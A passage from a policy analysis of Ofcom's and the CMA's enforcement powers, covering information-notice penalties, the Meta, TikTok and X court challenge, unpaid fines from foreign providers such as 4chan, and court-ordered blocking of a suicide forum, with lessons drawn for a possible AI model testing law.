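The table compares these penalties with the revenue of a company that takes in £10 billion a year. The last three rows show the penalties the regulators could impose on such a company.

| Penalty for not answering | Amount | Time the company takes to earn it |
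|---|---|---|
| AVS Group's daily penalty | £300 a day | About 1 second |
| Youngtek's fine | £100,000 | About 5 minutes |
| Euro Car Parks' fine | £473,000 | About 25 minutes |
| The same share of turnover as Euro Car Parks' fine | £75 million | Nearly 3 days |
| CMA's maximum fixed fine | £100 million | Nearly 4 days |
| Ofcom's maximum fine | £1 billion | More than 5 weeks |

The penalties Ofcom has imposed so far are small for a large company, which might even save money by paying them instead of complying. X told the High Court that answering Ofcom's request for content moderation data would cost it millions of pounds. A penalty of £300 a day comes to about £110,000 a year. If X's estimate was right, it could have ignored the request for ten years at that rate and still spent less than it would have on answering.

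However, Ofcom set those amounts for small websites, and it doesn't have to treat a large company the same way. The Euro Car Parks fine is a better guide because the CMA set it close to the legal maximum. At the same share of turnover, a £10 billion company would owe £75 million, which would certainly get its board's attention. The daily penalty could matter more because, unlike a fixed fine, it keeps growing until the company answers. At the CMA's maximum rate, it would reach £500 million over a year for the same company.

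Neither Act has yet led to a fine of that size for withholding information. Large companies have less to gain from ignoring a demand than obscure websites do, because the regulator knows who they are and they usually have UK staff and assets. They can afford to dispute the demand itself, and three did so in 2026.

### Meta, TikTok and X in the High Court

In February 2026 Ofcom sent information notices to Meta, TikTok and X. According to the Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), it asked for six kinds of information, including user numbers and the number of internal appeals by UK users against moderation decisions. It also asked how many posts the companies had removed or made less visible, and how many users had seen harmful content. Meta's notice covered seven of its services.

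The companies applied for judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. Lord Justice Rabinder Singh and Mrs Justice Collins Rice began hearing the case, *R (Meta Platforms Inc) v Office of Communications*, on 5 October and gave their decision on 30 October. They rejected all five grounds that the companies had raised between them. Hudson (2026), in *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*, calls the case the first legal test of Ofcom's power to demand data under the Act.

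In a witness statement, X called Ofcom's notice "the most burdensome" information request it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*). Meta objected that the request was too broad and detailed and had no clearly defined regulatory purpose. Ofcom replied that it needed the figures to judge whether the new regime was working, and that it had narrowed the request before the notices took effect.

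The court sided with Ofcom. According to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*, the companies had failed to show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome. A heavy burden was evidently not enough, because proportionality also depends on why the regulator needs the information. Ofcom needed it to oversee a whole industry, which can justify a good deal of work by three of its largest companies. Ofcom had also narrowed the request beforehand, which made it harder to portray the regulator as indifferent to the burden.

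Another part of the Act lets Ofcom require certain services to publish transparency reports. That part covers less information than Ofcom had asked for, and it could not take effect until June 2026. The companies argued that Ofcom was using its general power to get around these limits.

The judges accepted that a public body may not use a general power to avoid the safeguards attached to a more specific one, but they found that these two powers served different purposes. Transparency reports are meant for publication, whereas Ofcom wanted this data for its own use and might not be allowed to publish it. The judges also thought the later start date counted against the companies, because Parliament had wanted the new regime to work and was unlikely to have meant Ofcom to go without the information in the meantime. They refused permission for the companies' argument because they considered it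 too weak to deserve a full hearing.

TikTok argued that Ofcom had already made up its mind. It said Ofcom had wanted an in-house database of this kind since at least late 2024, and had looked for a legal justification afterwards. To win, TikTok had to show that a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility that Ofcom's mind was closed. The judges accepted that Ofcom may have wanted the data from early on. But a public body can lean strongly towards a decision as long as it remains open to persuasion, and Ofcom had consulted before issuing the notices.

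Both arguments could easily return under a testing law. AISI has worked with frontier models since 2023 and no doubt has firm views about what access it needs, so a developer could accuse it of having decided in advance. The ruling suggests that this claim would fail if AISI, or whichever body held the power, had consulted properly. The argument about separate rules is a greater risk. If Parliament wrote detailed safeguards for access to models alongside a broad power to demand information, a developer could say that the regulator was using the broad power to avoid the safeguards. Ofcom won because its two powers had clearly different purposes, and a badly drafted AI law might not separate its powers as clearly.

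### How long the court case delayed the data

The ruling came about eight months after Ofcom sent the notices. Some of that time would have passed anyway, because the companies were entitled to a reasonable period to collect the data. Applying for judicial review also does not automatically suspend a notice. But Hudson reports that the companies must provide the data now that they have lost, which suggests that at least some of it was still outstanding at the end of October.

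The delay was only a nuisance for Ofcom, because figures on content moderation are still useful eight months late, particularly if Ofcom means to collect them repeatedly. Crane (2026), in *Amy Rogers KC, Christopher Knight KC, Rupert Paines and Hannah Slarks*, describes the notices as the launch of a "rolling data-gathering regime", though this description comes from a barristers' chambers whose members acted for X and Meta. If it is right, the companies will bear the cost of complying more than once and will find it difficult to raise the same objections again.

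The same delay would do much more harm to pre-release testing. If results arrive eight months late, the public may have been using the model for most of that time, or the developer may already have replaced it. A testing law would need to specify what happens while a dispute is in court. Parliament could, for example, require the developer to comply before the court rules, or bar it from releasing the model until then. Barring release would give the developer a reason to resolve the dispute quickly.

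An appeal could prolong the dispute, though none of the three companies announced one on the day of the judgment. TikTok said it was considering the judgment, and Meta said it was disappointed and that gathering information on this scale went beyond what was "necessary or proportionate", according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). X did not immediately comment. Koopman (2026), in *Tech giants face tougher Ofcom demands after High Court ruling*, expects the companies to find it harder to resist Ofcom's requests. That seems right for requests for existing facts and figures, but the judges did not have to consider whether a regulator could insist on working access to a company's systems.

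## Can a UK regulator collect fines from companies abroad?

By October 2026, two providers had paid £135,000, less than 2% of the fines Ofcom had imposed under the Online Safety Act. Nearly all the fined companies are based abroad or do not say where they are based, so Ofcom may need foreign courts to help it collect, and those courts can refuse.

Ofcom had also not started civil recovery proceedings over any of the fines, as it confirmed in *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply of 9 July to a member of the public. The oldest fine was by then nearly nine months old. The payment figures therefore show how few of these companies pay voluntarily, but they are much weaker evidence of what a court could make them pay.

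### Who has paid?

Ofcom did not name the two payers in its letter to the Lords committee. It has also refused freedom of information requests for payment details, because the Communications Act 2003 restricts what it can disclose about individual businesses. One payer is Itai Tech, the "nudify" company, which paid £55,000. The other is almost certainly First Time Videos, which Ofcom fined the remaining £80,000 in June 2026. No other provider's fines total £80,000. The timing also fits, because when Ofcom had fined six companies, Hoddinott and Storey of the radio station LBC reported only one payment, of £55,000.

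These were two of the three smallest totals, and neither company had refused outright to answer Ofcom's questions. Most of the companies that ignored Ofcom's questions have also ignored its fines.

At least one of the companies that paid was probably overseas. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply of 18 August, gives a total of £6.1 million in fines, excluding daily penalties, for nine companies that are outside the UK or do not state a location. That is exactly the sum of the fixed fines on the 11 providers if we leave out Itai Tech and Xgroovy's provider, which Ofcom did not fine until September. The match is imperfect because the total is supposed to cover fines only up to 30 June, and Ofcom's log dates the Fapello decision to 9 July. If these are the same nine companies, Itai Tech was the only UK company in the group, and the nine had paid £80,000 of their £6.1 million,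 or 1.3%.

Some of the unpaid money may not have been overdue in October. Ofcom gave AVS Group about four months to pay. If it gave the providers of Fapello and Xgroovy the same amount of time, their combined £1.36 million was not yet due. Excluding those fines raises the share collected to only about 2.4%.

### Recovering a debt in the UK

Ofcom has no trouble collecting fines from most of the companies it regulates. According to its *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026), it issued fines of £47.2 million across all its work in the year to March 2026 and collected £47.1 million. Some of the money collected may relate to fines from the year before, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same cases. A large part of the total came from Virgin Media, which Ofcom fined for putting vulnerable customers at risk when it moved them to digital landlines. Virgin Media has a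 network, staff and millions of customers in Britain, so it could not easily refuse to pay.

If a company with UK assets refused to pay, Ofcom would ask a UK court to confirm that the company owes the money, which is called a judgment debt. Bailiffs could then seize the company's property to cover it. Griffiths calls this process "relatively straightforward". By this stage the company has usually lost its best chance to dispute the breach, which was to appeal Ofcom's decision to the Upper Tribunal.

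Whether a UK regulator can collect a fine depends on where the company keeps its assets, and the company's nationality makes little difference. If an American company had enough money in a London bank account to cover the fine, Ofcom could collect it without going to an American court. Ofcom could struggle to collect from a company registered in Britain whose only asset was a website.

### Recovering a debt abroad

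When a provider has no UK assets, Ofcom first has to work out who owes the money. Griffiths says some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where the company register reveals little about them. Ofcom often has to ask foreign law enforcement agencies and private specialists to find a company's assets and the people behind it. For example, Ofcom has fined the provider of the site Fapello £630,000 without knowing who it is.

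Ofcom then needs someone it can deliver the court papers to, because a court will usually want to know that the defendant had proper notice of the case. This can be very difficult to prove if the provider has no named director and no real office.

Even a judgment from an English court has no automatic force in another country. Ofcom would have to ask a court in the country where the company's assets are to recognise it. The 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments provides for such recognition, but only in civil and commercial matters. The law firm Katten's *A Byrne Storm Is Brewing* points out that the convention excludes administrative matters, and a regulator's fine looks very much like one. Ofcom would probably have to rely on each country's own rules instead.

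The cost of all this could easily exceed a fine as small as Im.ge's £20,000. Ofcom also has to hand the fines it collects to the Exchequer, so it cannot use them to fund further recoveries. The main reason to pursue a small foreign debt is to persuade other companies that ignoring Ofcom is risky. That may justify spending £100,000 to recover £20,000 once or twice, but it is unlikely to justify doing so every time.

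Ofcom seems to have been slow to prepare for this. In its July reply, it said it held no policy, guidance or internal procedure on recovering unpaid Online Safety Act fines. Yet it had chosen to start with small services, most of them overseas, and could have foreseen that many would not pay. By October, it had begun work on recovering the debts of every company that had missed its deadline. It had also asked Parliament to consider letting it seek to block a service solely for not paying.

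Criminal law can put pressure on individuals. Katten notes that people who commit offences under the Act from overseas may risk arrest if they travel to the UK. This could worry a director who has ignored an information notice, which can be an offence. It would not help the regulator collect a fine from a company that answered every question but refused to pay.

### When a website changes hands

A fine can also become hard to collect if the company transfers its websites to another provider, as 8579 LLC apparently did when four of its sites moved to Reply Buzzer days before Ofcom's final decision. Only 8579 LLC owes the £1.4 million in fines, and it may now have little for a creditor to seize if the sites were its main source of income. Reply Buzzer can earn money from the sites without owing any of that debt. To penalise Reply Buzzer, Ofcom has to prove that it broke the law itself, in a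 new case with a new provisional notice and another chance to reply. That case began 205 days after the first one.

The transfer may have been an ordinary sale, but an owner who wanted to avoid a fine could do the same thing cheaply. Ofcom's procedure also allows time for it. 8579 LLC had 93 days between the provisional notice and the final decision, which is more than enough to register a company and edit some terms of service. A business with offices, employees and long-term contracts would find it much harder to move everything of value to a new owner in that time.

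### Ofcom's case against 4chan

4chan is an American image board where people post anonymously. It has contested Ofcom's authority more openly than any other company Ofcom has fined, so Ofcom faces legal as well as practical difficulties in that case. The site's operator and their contact address are publicly known.

Ofcom decided that the Act applied to 4chan partly because of what the company had told potential advertisers. According to the court's account in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), 4chan claimed that it had over 20 million visitors a month and that more than 7% of its users were British. That is about 1.4 million people, its largest audience outside the United States, although other estimates are lower.

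On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent 4chan an information notice asking for its written assessment of the risk of illegal content. In a second notice, Ofcom asked about its worldwide revenue. 4chan supplied neither, and on 12 August Ofcom issued a provisional notice proposing a £20,000 fine. 4chan replied that the US Constitution protected it and that Ofcom had not served the papers properly. Hugo's *4chan Challenges Ofcom's Jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act* reports that 4chan also said publicly that it would not pay. Ofcom confirmed the fine in October and imposed much larger ones the following March.

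| Date | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | Not answering two information notices | £20,000 |
| 14 October to 12 December 2025 | Continuing not to answer, at £100 a day | £6,000 |
| 19 March 2026 | No effective age checks for pornography | £450,000 |
| 19 March 2026 | Failures over its illegal content risk assessment | £50,000 |
| 19 March 2026 | Missing information in its terms of service | £20,000 |

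The total is £546,000. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply dated 2 March, explains that Ofcom capped the daily penalty at 60 days because it considered this proportionate to the breach. From mid-December, 4chan could therefore keep withholding the two documents without owing any more for it.

4chan has treated the fines as a joke. When Ofcom sent payment details and renewed its demand for the £520,000 it had imposed in March, 4chan's American lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. He had sent Ofcom at least one hamster picture before.

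### The lawsuit in Washington

On 27 August 2025, 4chan and Lolcow LLC, which runs the discussion forum Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in the federal district court in Washington, DC. They asked the court to declare that Ofcom could not enforce the Act against them. Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Ask Federal US Court to Declare Unenforceability* (2025) reports that they accused Ofcom of deliberately undermining American competitiveness and the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the US government.

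They also relied on Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for most of what their users post. Ofcom replied that no American court could hear the case because Ofcom was part of the British state. According to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void*, Ofcom compared itself to the FCC, the US communications regulator, and argued that nobody could sue the FCC in London over a regulatory dispute.

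Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, people generally cannot sue a foreign government or its agencies in American courts. The Act makes an exception for commercial activity, and 4chan and Kiwi Farms argued that this covered Ofcom because it charges companies fees. Judge Rudolph Contreras found that Ofcom had instead been regulating, which private businesses do not ordinarily do, and he dismissed the case on 15 September 2026.

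In *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, Curcio (2026) stresses that this decision was narrow. Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment, or whether Ofcom could collect its fines in America. He wrote that the companies had tried to use the courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". They could still challenge Ofcom in Britain, or defend themselves in America if Ofcom tried to collect its fines there. Ofcom welcomed the ruling and said it could continue to carry out its duties.

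Ofcom won the lawsuit but still incurred legal costs. It has refused to disclose them, saying the figure would weaken its position when it next negotiates with law firms. Byrne says 4chan's American lawyers worked for free.

### What the judge said about collecting the fines

Contreras also discussed what might happen if Ofcom tried to collect, and his remarks were discouraging for Ofcom. They do not bind any court that later considers the question, because he did not need to answer it to dismiss the case.

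4chan and Kiwi Farms say they have nothing outside the United States, so the judge thought Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment there. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. He cited a 1995 decision in which a court refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment.

This would help 4chan only if its constitutional arguments are correct, and they may be stronger against some fines than others. Most of the money is for failing to check ages before showing pornography, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires many pornography sites to check visitors' ages. A demand for a written assessment of illegal content may be easier to challenge, because British law bans some speech that American law protects.

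Contreras then raised a second problem that does not depend on free speech. American courts do not necessarily have to enforce a foreign judgment that is penal, meaning it punishes a defendant instead of compensating someone. On that point, he wrote, 4chan and Kiwi Farms "may find a receptive audience". According to *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), neither side had argued the issue, so another judge might see it differently after hearing from both.

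The second problem could affect many more UK regulators than the first, because a fine for hiding booking fees, or for refusing to submit an AI model for testing, would also be a punishment payable to the state. If American courts applied the rule on penal judgments to such fines, a company with assets only in the United States could refuse to pay without showing that the UK law restricted its speech.

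### Has Ofcom admitted defeat?

Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave evidence to a Commons committee on 20 October 2026. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an account by the political website Guido Fawkes, which reported that Dawes confirmed nine of the 11 providers had not paid. According to that account, four of the nine had blocked visitors who appeared to be in the UK, and three were still operating unchanged. The account does not explain what the other two had done.

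Byrne quotes Dawes as also saying that if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, it would at some point have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money". Guido Fawkes and Byrne both took this as an admission of defeat. Byrne, who represents 4chan, also argues that the American ruling has in practice ended the matter, and that Ofcom cannot enforce the Act in America.

He is probably right about 4chan's £546,000. Ofcom would be bringing an expensive case in US courts, where one judge has already suggested two reasons to refuse, and a defeat would encourage other American companies not to pay. But Dawes was speaking about what would happen if foreign courts obstructed Ofcom, and most of the unpaid fines are owed by other companies, some of which may be in countries whose courts are more willing to help.

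Byrne's own figures also suggest that few American companies think it worthwhile to defy Ofcom openly, as 4chan has, even with a lawyer willing to act for free. He says Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, have refused. The others may not all have complied, since a company can ignore a letter without saying so.

Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told the same hearing that he did not want to judge the regulator by its fines, and described the aim as "not just fines or keeping score, but genuinely changing behaviours" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). This is a fair way to assess a regulator, but collection still matters, because if companies learn that Ofcom cannot collect, the next fine will do less to change behaviour.

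### The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills

Contreras noted that Congress could allow lawsuits against foreign governments, within constitutional limits. Two bills would do so for cases like 4chan's. In October 2026, the GRANITE Act was before both the House of Representatives and the Senate, and the HOMEFRONT Act was before the House. According to Byrne, who is campaigning for GRANITE, either bill would remove sovereign immunity from foreign bodies that censor Americans and let the people they target sue in federal court.

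Neither bill had become law by then. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed.

If such a bill passed, Ofcom could no longer end a case like 4chan's by claiming sovereign immunity. It would have to argue about the First Amendment or risk losing by default. An American company that won damages might then struggle to collect them, as Ofcom does with its fines, because it would have to find British government assets in America or persuade a British court to enforce the judgment. Even so, the cost of defending such cases could make Ofcom more reluctant to pursue small American websites.

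### Is Ofcom regulating UK services or censoring American speech?

Ofcom argues that a company serving people in the UK has duties to them, wherever its offices and servers are. Countries apply this principle to most other products. A foreign toymaker that sells in Britain has to meet British safety rules, even if it already meets its own country's. The argument is particularly strong against 4chan, which has used its British audience to attract advertisers. 4chan could also meet some of the duties without changing anything for Americans, for instance by checking the ages of only its UK visitors.

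4chan and Kiwi Farms reply that they have never entered Britain. They publish material from the United States that they regard as lawful there, and people elsewhere choose to visit. If every country could fine every website that its residents can open, a small American forum might have to follow the speech laws of nearly 200 governments, some far more restrictive than Britain's. The two sites also object to Ofcom's methods. By their account, its first notice to 4chan warned of arrest and up to two years in prison, which is an alarming letter for an American to receive from a foreign agency.

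Both arguments have some force, but the toy comparison is weaker for speech because a toymaker chooses to ship its goods to Britain, whereas a website is available there by default unless its owner blocks access. But geoblocking is cheap, and a company that doesn't want to be subject to British law can use it. 4chan has a weaker case than a site that never sought British visitors or earned anything from them.

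Ofcom and 4chan are closer on blocking than their language suggests. Byrne accepts that the UK has a sovereign right to block 4chan within its borders, and says his client has already taken that possibility into account. But 4chan refuses to do the blocking itself, or to pay Ofcom a fine for refusing.

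## When can Ofcom have a service blocked in the UK?

Ofcom cannot block a website itself, so it has to ask a court for an order called a business disruption measure. The order binds other companies instead of the provider, so it can work without the provider's co-operation or a foreign court's help. Needing one or the other is the main weakness of fining a foreign provider.

Ofcom does not appear to have obtained a blocking order by early December 2026. It came closest in May 2026, when it was preparing to apply for one to block an online suicide forum. Two months later, it announced that the law no longer allowed it to apply.

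### What a court can order

A service restriction order applies to businesses that help a site operate or lead people to it. Section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* gives payment firms, advertising networks, search engines and social networks as examples. The court can make them withdraw from the site or stop showing its content, even if they have to end a contract. This could badly hurt a pornography site that depends on British subscribers, but it would matter much less to a free forum whose owner doesn't need the money.

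An access restriction order applies to companies that can cut off access to a site, such as internet providers and app stores. Under Section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can ask for one only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm to people in the UK, or would be unlikely to prevent it. Ofcom does not have to try this milder order first, but it must show why the milder order would not be enough.

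The companies that carry out an order may have done nothing wrong, so the court has to consider their rights as well as those of the service's provider and its UK users. Every order needs an end date and should, as far as possible, affect only people in the UK. When internet providers block a site, they should avoid cutting off access to anything else.

### What Ofcom has to prove

To get a full order, Ofcom has to satisfy the court that the provider broke a duty under the Act and is still breaking it. Ofcom also needs one of four reasons to apply: the provider ignored steps that Ofcom ordered; the provider left a fine unpaid in a case where Ofcom ordered no steps; the provider is likely to ignore any steps Ofcom orders; or the circumstances, including the risk of harm, justify applying before Ofcom has finished its own process. Ofcom can also apply if a provider keeps ignoring a notice to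 deal with terrorist content or child sexual abuse material.

In an urgent case, Ofcom can therefore apply for a full order without even having issued a provisional notice of contravention. But it must still prove the breach. An interim order, which Section 145 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* provides for, has a lower test:

| | Full order | Interim order |
|---|---|---|
| The breach | The provider has broken a duty and is still breaking it | The provider is likely to be breaking a duty |
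| Why the court should act now | One of the four reasons above | The likely harm is too serious to wait for proof of the breach |
| What else the court considers | Whether the order is appropriate to prevent harm in the UK, and proportionate to the risk | Whether an application for a full order appears likely to succeed at first sight |
| When the order ends | On the date the court sets | On the date the court sets, or when the court decides on a full order, if sooner |

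Section 147 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* applies the same lower test to interim blocks by internet providers and app stores.

Griffiths told the Lords committee that showing a likely breach, which Ofcom must do to get an interim order, takes a similar level of evidence to securing a full order. If so, asking for an interim order would save Ofcom little time, even in the emergencies for which Parliament presumably intended it.

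### The suicide forum

Ofcom has chosen not to name the forum or its provider, which is in the United States. It found that the site carried suicide guides and posts encouraging people to take their own lives, both of which can be illegal in the UK. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, had linked the forum to at least 133 UK deaths by late 2025, according to Computer Weekly. The foundation later raised its count to at least 164.

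The authorities had known about the site for years. In November 2023, just after the Act became law, ITV News' *Suicide forum linked to 50 UK deaths blocked to most users* (2023) reported that the forum had blocked UK visitors who were not already members. Access by existing members was again the main problem in 2026.

The first service Ofcom investigated under the Act was an online suicide discussion forum. Ofcom opened the investigation on 9 April 2025, less than a month after the illegal content duties began. It had already sent the provider an information notice under a programme on risk assessments (Ofcom, *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum*, 2025).

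The provider repeatedly argued that UK rules did not apply to it because it was in the United States. It nevertheless introduced a geoblock on 1 July, which turned away visitors whose internet addresses appeared to be British. The page those visitors saw promoted ways around the block, and the provider removed that advice only after Ofcom intervened. Ofcom then kept the case open but gave it a lower priority while monitoring the block.

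On 4 November, the charity Samaritans gave Ofcom evidence that people in the UK could still reach the forum. Ofcom (2025) confirmed that a copy of the site under a different domain name was open to UK visitors until at least 6 November. The copy went offline shortly after Ofcom contacted the provider, but Ofcom no longer trusted the block and made the case a priority again. In January 2026 it warned the provider that it was prepared to seek a court order.

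Ofcom issued the provisional notice on 27 February and gave the provider 10 working days to reply, half as long as it gave the pornography companies (Ofcom, 2026). On 13 May it fined the provider £950,000 for breaches it called "serious and deliberate" (Ofcom, 2026). Some of the guides had been on the forum for years, and the provider had pinned or reposted many of them. The fine came 399 days after the investigation opened, compared with a median of about ten months for the pornography cases.

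By then, the one important gap left in the geoblock was that registered members could still log in from the UK without a VPN, a tool that can hide a user's location. *Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) explains that this access helped keep the forum within the Act's scope. Ofcom gave the forum's provider until 28 May to comply and said it was preparing an application to have internet providers block the site.

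The provider then stopped registered members from logging in as well. On 20 July, Ofcom (2026) announced that the "vast majority" of people in the UK could no longer reach the forum without a VPN, and that it had run out of legal options. The provider had not paid its fine.

### Why Ofcom could not apply for a block

Ofcom could not apply to the court because there was no longer a continuing breach. The Act covers a service only as it operates in the UK or affects UK users. Once the provider had blocked nearly all UK users, Ofcom could not identify any further change that would materially reduce UK access without affecting users elsewhere. The provider could leave the guides online in other countries.

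Ofcom must first establish a continuing breach, however dangerous the site is. The court then considers the risk of harm when it decides whether an order is justified.

The unpaid fine did not give Ofcom grounds for an order either. Under section 144, non-payment is a reason for an order only when the breach is continuing and Ofcom's decision imposed no other steps. Ofcom had ordered the forum to carry out a risk assessment, remove illegal content and improve its complaints process. So even if the breach had continued into the summer, Ofcom would have had to rely on another reason, such as the provider's failure to take those steps.

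Ofcom considered asking for a conditional order, which would have taken effect automatically if the provider lifted its geoblock, but concluded that the Act has no mechanism for this. It also could not start a criminal case, because the Act makes only certain breaches criminal and rules out prosecution after Ofcom has imposed a fine.

Ofcom's reading of the Act is debatable. In a November 2025 letter, bereaved families and the Molly Rose Foundation (2025) pointed out that the Act can apply to any service "capable of being used" in the UK. People can use the forum through a VPN, and Ofcom acknowledges that a very small number of members can still log in without one. But if VPN access were enough to bring a site under the Act, a foreign site could never leave the Act's scope by blocking British visitors, and would have less reason to block them. Ofcom's approach is more workable, although Ofcom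 did not ask a court to confirm it.

Determined users could have used a VPN to get past a court-ordered block by internet providers, just as they can with a geoblock. The order would still have been worth having because the forum, which had already left one copy of its site open, could not have removed the block or forgotten to apply it to a new copy. However, Ofcom might have needed the court's permission to extend the block to each new address.

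Ofcom got some of the same protection without going to court. Major search engines removed links to the forum after the investigation. Ofcom also wrote to internet providers to confirm that they can use their content filters to block suicide material, even though its net neutrality guidance says they should generally treat all traffic equally. These measures depend on the companies choosing to keep them, and many customers can turn their filters off.

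### Was Ofcom too slow?

Long before July, bereaved families and the Molly Rose Foundation thought so. When Ofcom revived the case in November 2025, the charity's chief executive, Andy Burrows, said Ofcom had heard several weeks earlier that people in the UK were still using the forum (Molly Rose Foundation's *Families criticise Ofcom suicide forum decision*). The charity also said other families had contacted it about suspected deaths since the geoblock began. In December, 28 MPs signed a letter calling for urgent action, according to the charity.

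In the Molly Rose Foundation's *Ofcom fines online suicide forum £950,000 after campaign by survivors*, Burrows welcomed the fine but said the process had taken "an interminable amount of time" and that more people had died while it went on. Adele Zeynep Walton, whose sister died in 2022 after visiting the forum, said families "had to fight every step". She and other relatives want a public inquiry into how the state dealt with the site, as well as criminal action against people who encourage suicide on it.

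The July announcement sharpened the criticism. Burrows said it would "result in more lost lives" and objected that Ofcom had published it on the day a new prime minister was named. According to the news report *Ofcom unable to take further legal action against suicide forum*, Ofcom replied that it had decided only days earlier, after months of work on every legal route, and had told the families that morning. Samaritans said the outcome raised serious questions about whether the Act was fit for purpose.

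Ofcom has responded to the broader criticism that it is slow by saying that the law limits its pace. In evidence to the Lords committee, quoted in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), Ofcom lists its obligations to consult on policy, gather robust evidence, consider human rights and let companies respond. Smith, who writes about internet law, thinks this fairly describes the constraints on a regulator with such wide powers. Ofcom also told the committee it was committed to finding ways to work faster.

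This explains why the codes of practice took so long, but it is a weaker defence of how Ofcom handled the forum case. The forum did not introduce its geoblock until 83 days after Ofcom opened the investigation. The Act already allowed Ofcom to go to court before finishing an investigation if the risk of harm justified it. In January 2026 Ofcom said it was prepared to apply to the court "swiftly" after the provider's deadline to reply. That deadline passed in mid-March, but in May Ofcom was still preparing its application, even though it had found that the breach was continuing.

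An earlier application might not have produced an order, because the provider could have tightened its geoblock as soon as it learned of the hearing. Ofcom can, however, ask a court to act without notifying the provider. Even without an order, an earlier application might have pressured the provider into closing the gap for registered members months sooner.

Ofcom may also have been cautious because nobody had tested these powers. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in October that Ofcom would not take "stupid" risks in key legal cases. He also said it would not give up when it reached the limits of the Act, and might ask for more powers. A defeat in the first application could make later ones harder, but waiting was unusually dangerous with a site linked to this many deaths.

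Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary who helped develop the policy behind the Act, made a broader version of this criticism on 3 November, saying that the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take (Communications and Digital Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He was discussing online safety in general, but the forum case gives his argument some support, at least for the period before the final geoblock.

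### The powers Ofcom has asked for

The Lords committee asked Ofcom how Parliament could strengthen business disruption measures. Griffiths replied on 6 October with five suggestions:

| Current position | Ofcom's suggestion |
|---|---|
| The provider must still be breaking the law | Let Ofcom seek a pre-emptive order against a service that has stopped breaking the law but could easily become available again |
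| An unpaid fine is not enough by itself | Let Ofcom seek an order for non-payment alone |
| For an interim order, a breach must be likely | Require only grounds to suspect a breach, together with urgency and a risk of serious harm to the public interest |
| The Act does not expressly provide for orders that extend to copies of a site | Make clear that Ofcom can get a "dynamic" order and add new copies without returning to court |
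| Only a court can impose interim measures | Let Ofcom itself require a provider to take interim action in urgent cases |

A pre-emptive order would deal most directly with the suicide forum. It would barely affect a provider that intended to keep its geoblock, because the site would already be unavailable in the UK. But a court would be acting against a service that was no longer breaking the law. Smith argues that companies should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what they must do to comply, and Ofcom has repeatedly told them that they may block UK visitors instead of adding safety measures. Parliament could reduce this problem by limiting pre-emptive orders to providers that Ofcom has already found in breach.

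Orders over unpaid fines would probably work best against services that still make money in the UK. A pornography site that had introduced age checks but refused to pay its fine could lose its UK customers or its payment processing. A site that had already left the UK would have little income there to lose, so an order would put less pressure on it to pay.

Lowering the test for an interim order could save time at the start of a case, when people may be at greatest risk. It would also increase the chance of blocking a lawful service by mistake. A short time limit on the order would reduce the damage from such a mistake, and the court would still have to approve the order.

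The power to require interim action would be the fastest, since Ofcom would not need to go to court. But it would rely on the provider to act, and the companies that have ignored Ofcom's fines might ignore the requirement too. It would be more useful against a large company with UK staff and assets than against the forum. Griffiths accepts that the power would need limits and safeguards.

In October, three companies that had not paid their fines were reportedly still operating unchanged. If they are still breaking the law, Ofcom can ask a court for an order against them under its existing powers, provided it can show that the order would be proportionate to the risk of harm.

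### The government's response

The government does not appear to have replied publicly to the five suggestions by early December. Ofcom said in July that it was working with ministers on whether to strengthen its blocking powers, and that any change would be for the government and Parliament to decide.

The Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, promised new online safety legislation on 8 September, four weeks before Griffiths sent his letter. According to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), it would require major technology platforms to build protections for children into devices, after Apple and Google offered changes she considered inadequate. The bill could be a convenient way to change court-ordered blocks, but her statement did not mention them, and she gave no date for introducing it beyond "as soon as we can".

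## Did services change their behaviour after Ofcom acted?

Most companies that have not paid their fines seem to have changed what they do in the UK. According to Guido Fawkes's account of the Commons hearing on 20 October 2026, four of the nine had blocked UK visitors and three were carrying on as before.

Ofcom's announcements broadly support this. The providers of Fapello, Xgroovy and the suicide forum have blocked the UK without paying. Itai Tech also blocked the UK but had paid, so either another non-payer has also blocked the UK or the account counted Itai Tech by mistake. Kick Online and Youngtek have added age checks, which probably explains the two companies missing from the account. At least five of the nine, and perhaps six, have therefore changed their behaviour without paying.

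It is harder to tell whether services changed because Ofcom acted. Many pornography sites added age checks when the law took effect, before Ofcom had fined anyone, and some of the companies it later pursued might have added them anyway.

### The four outcomes

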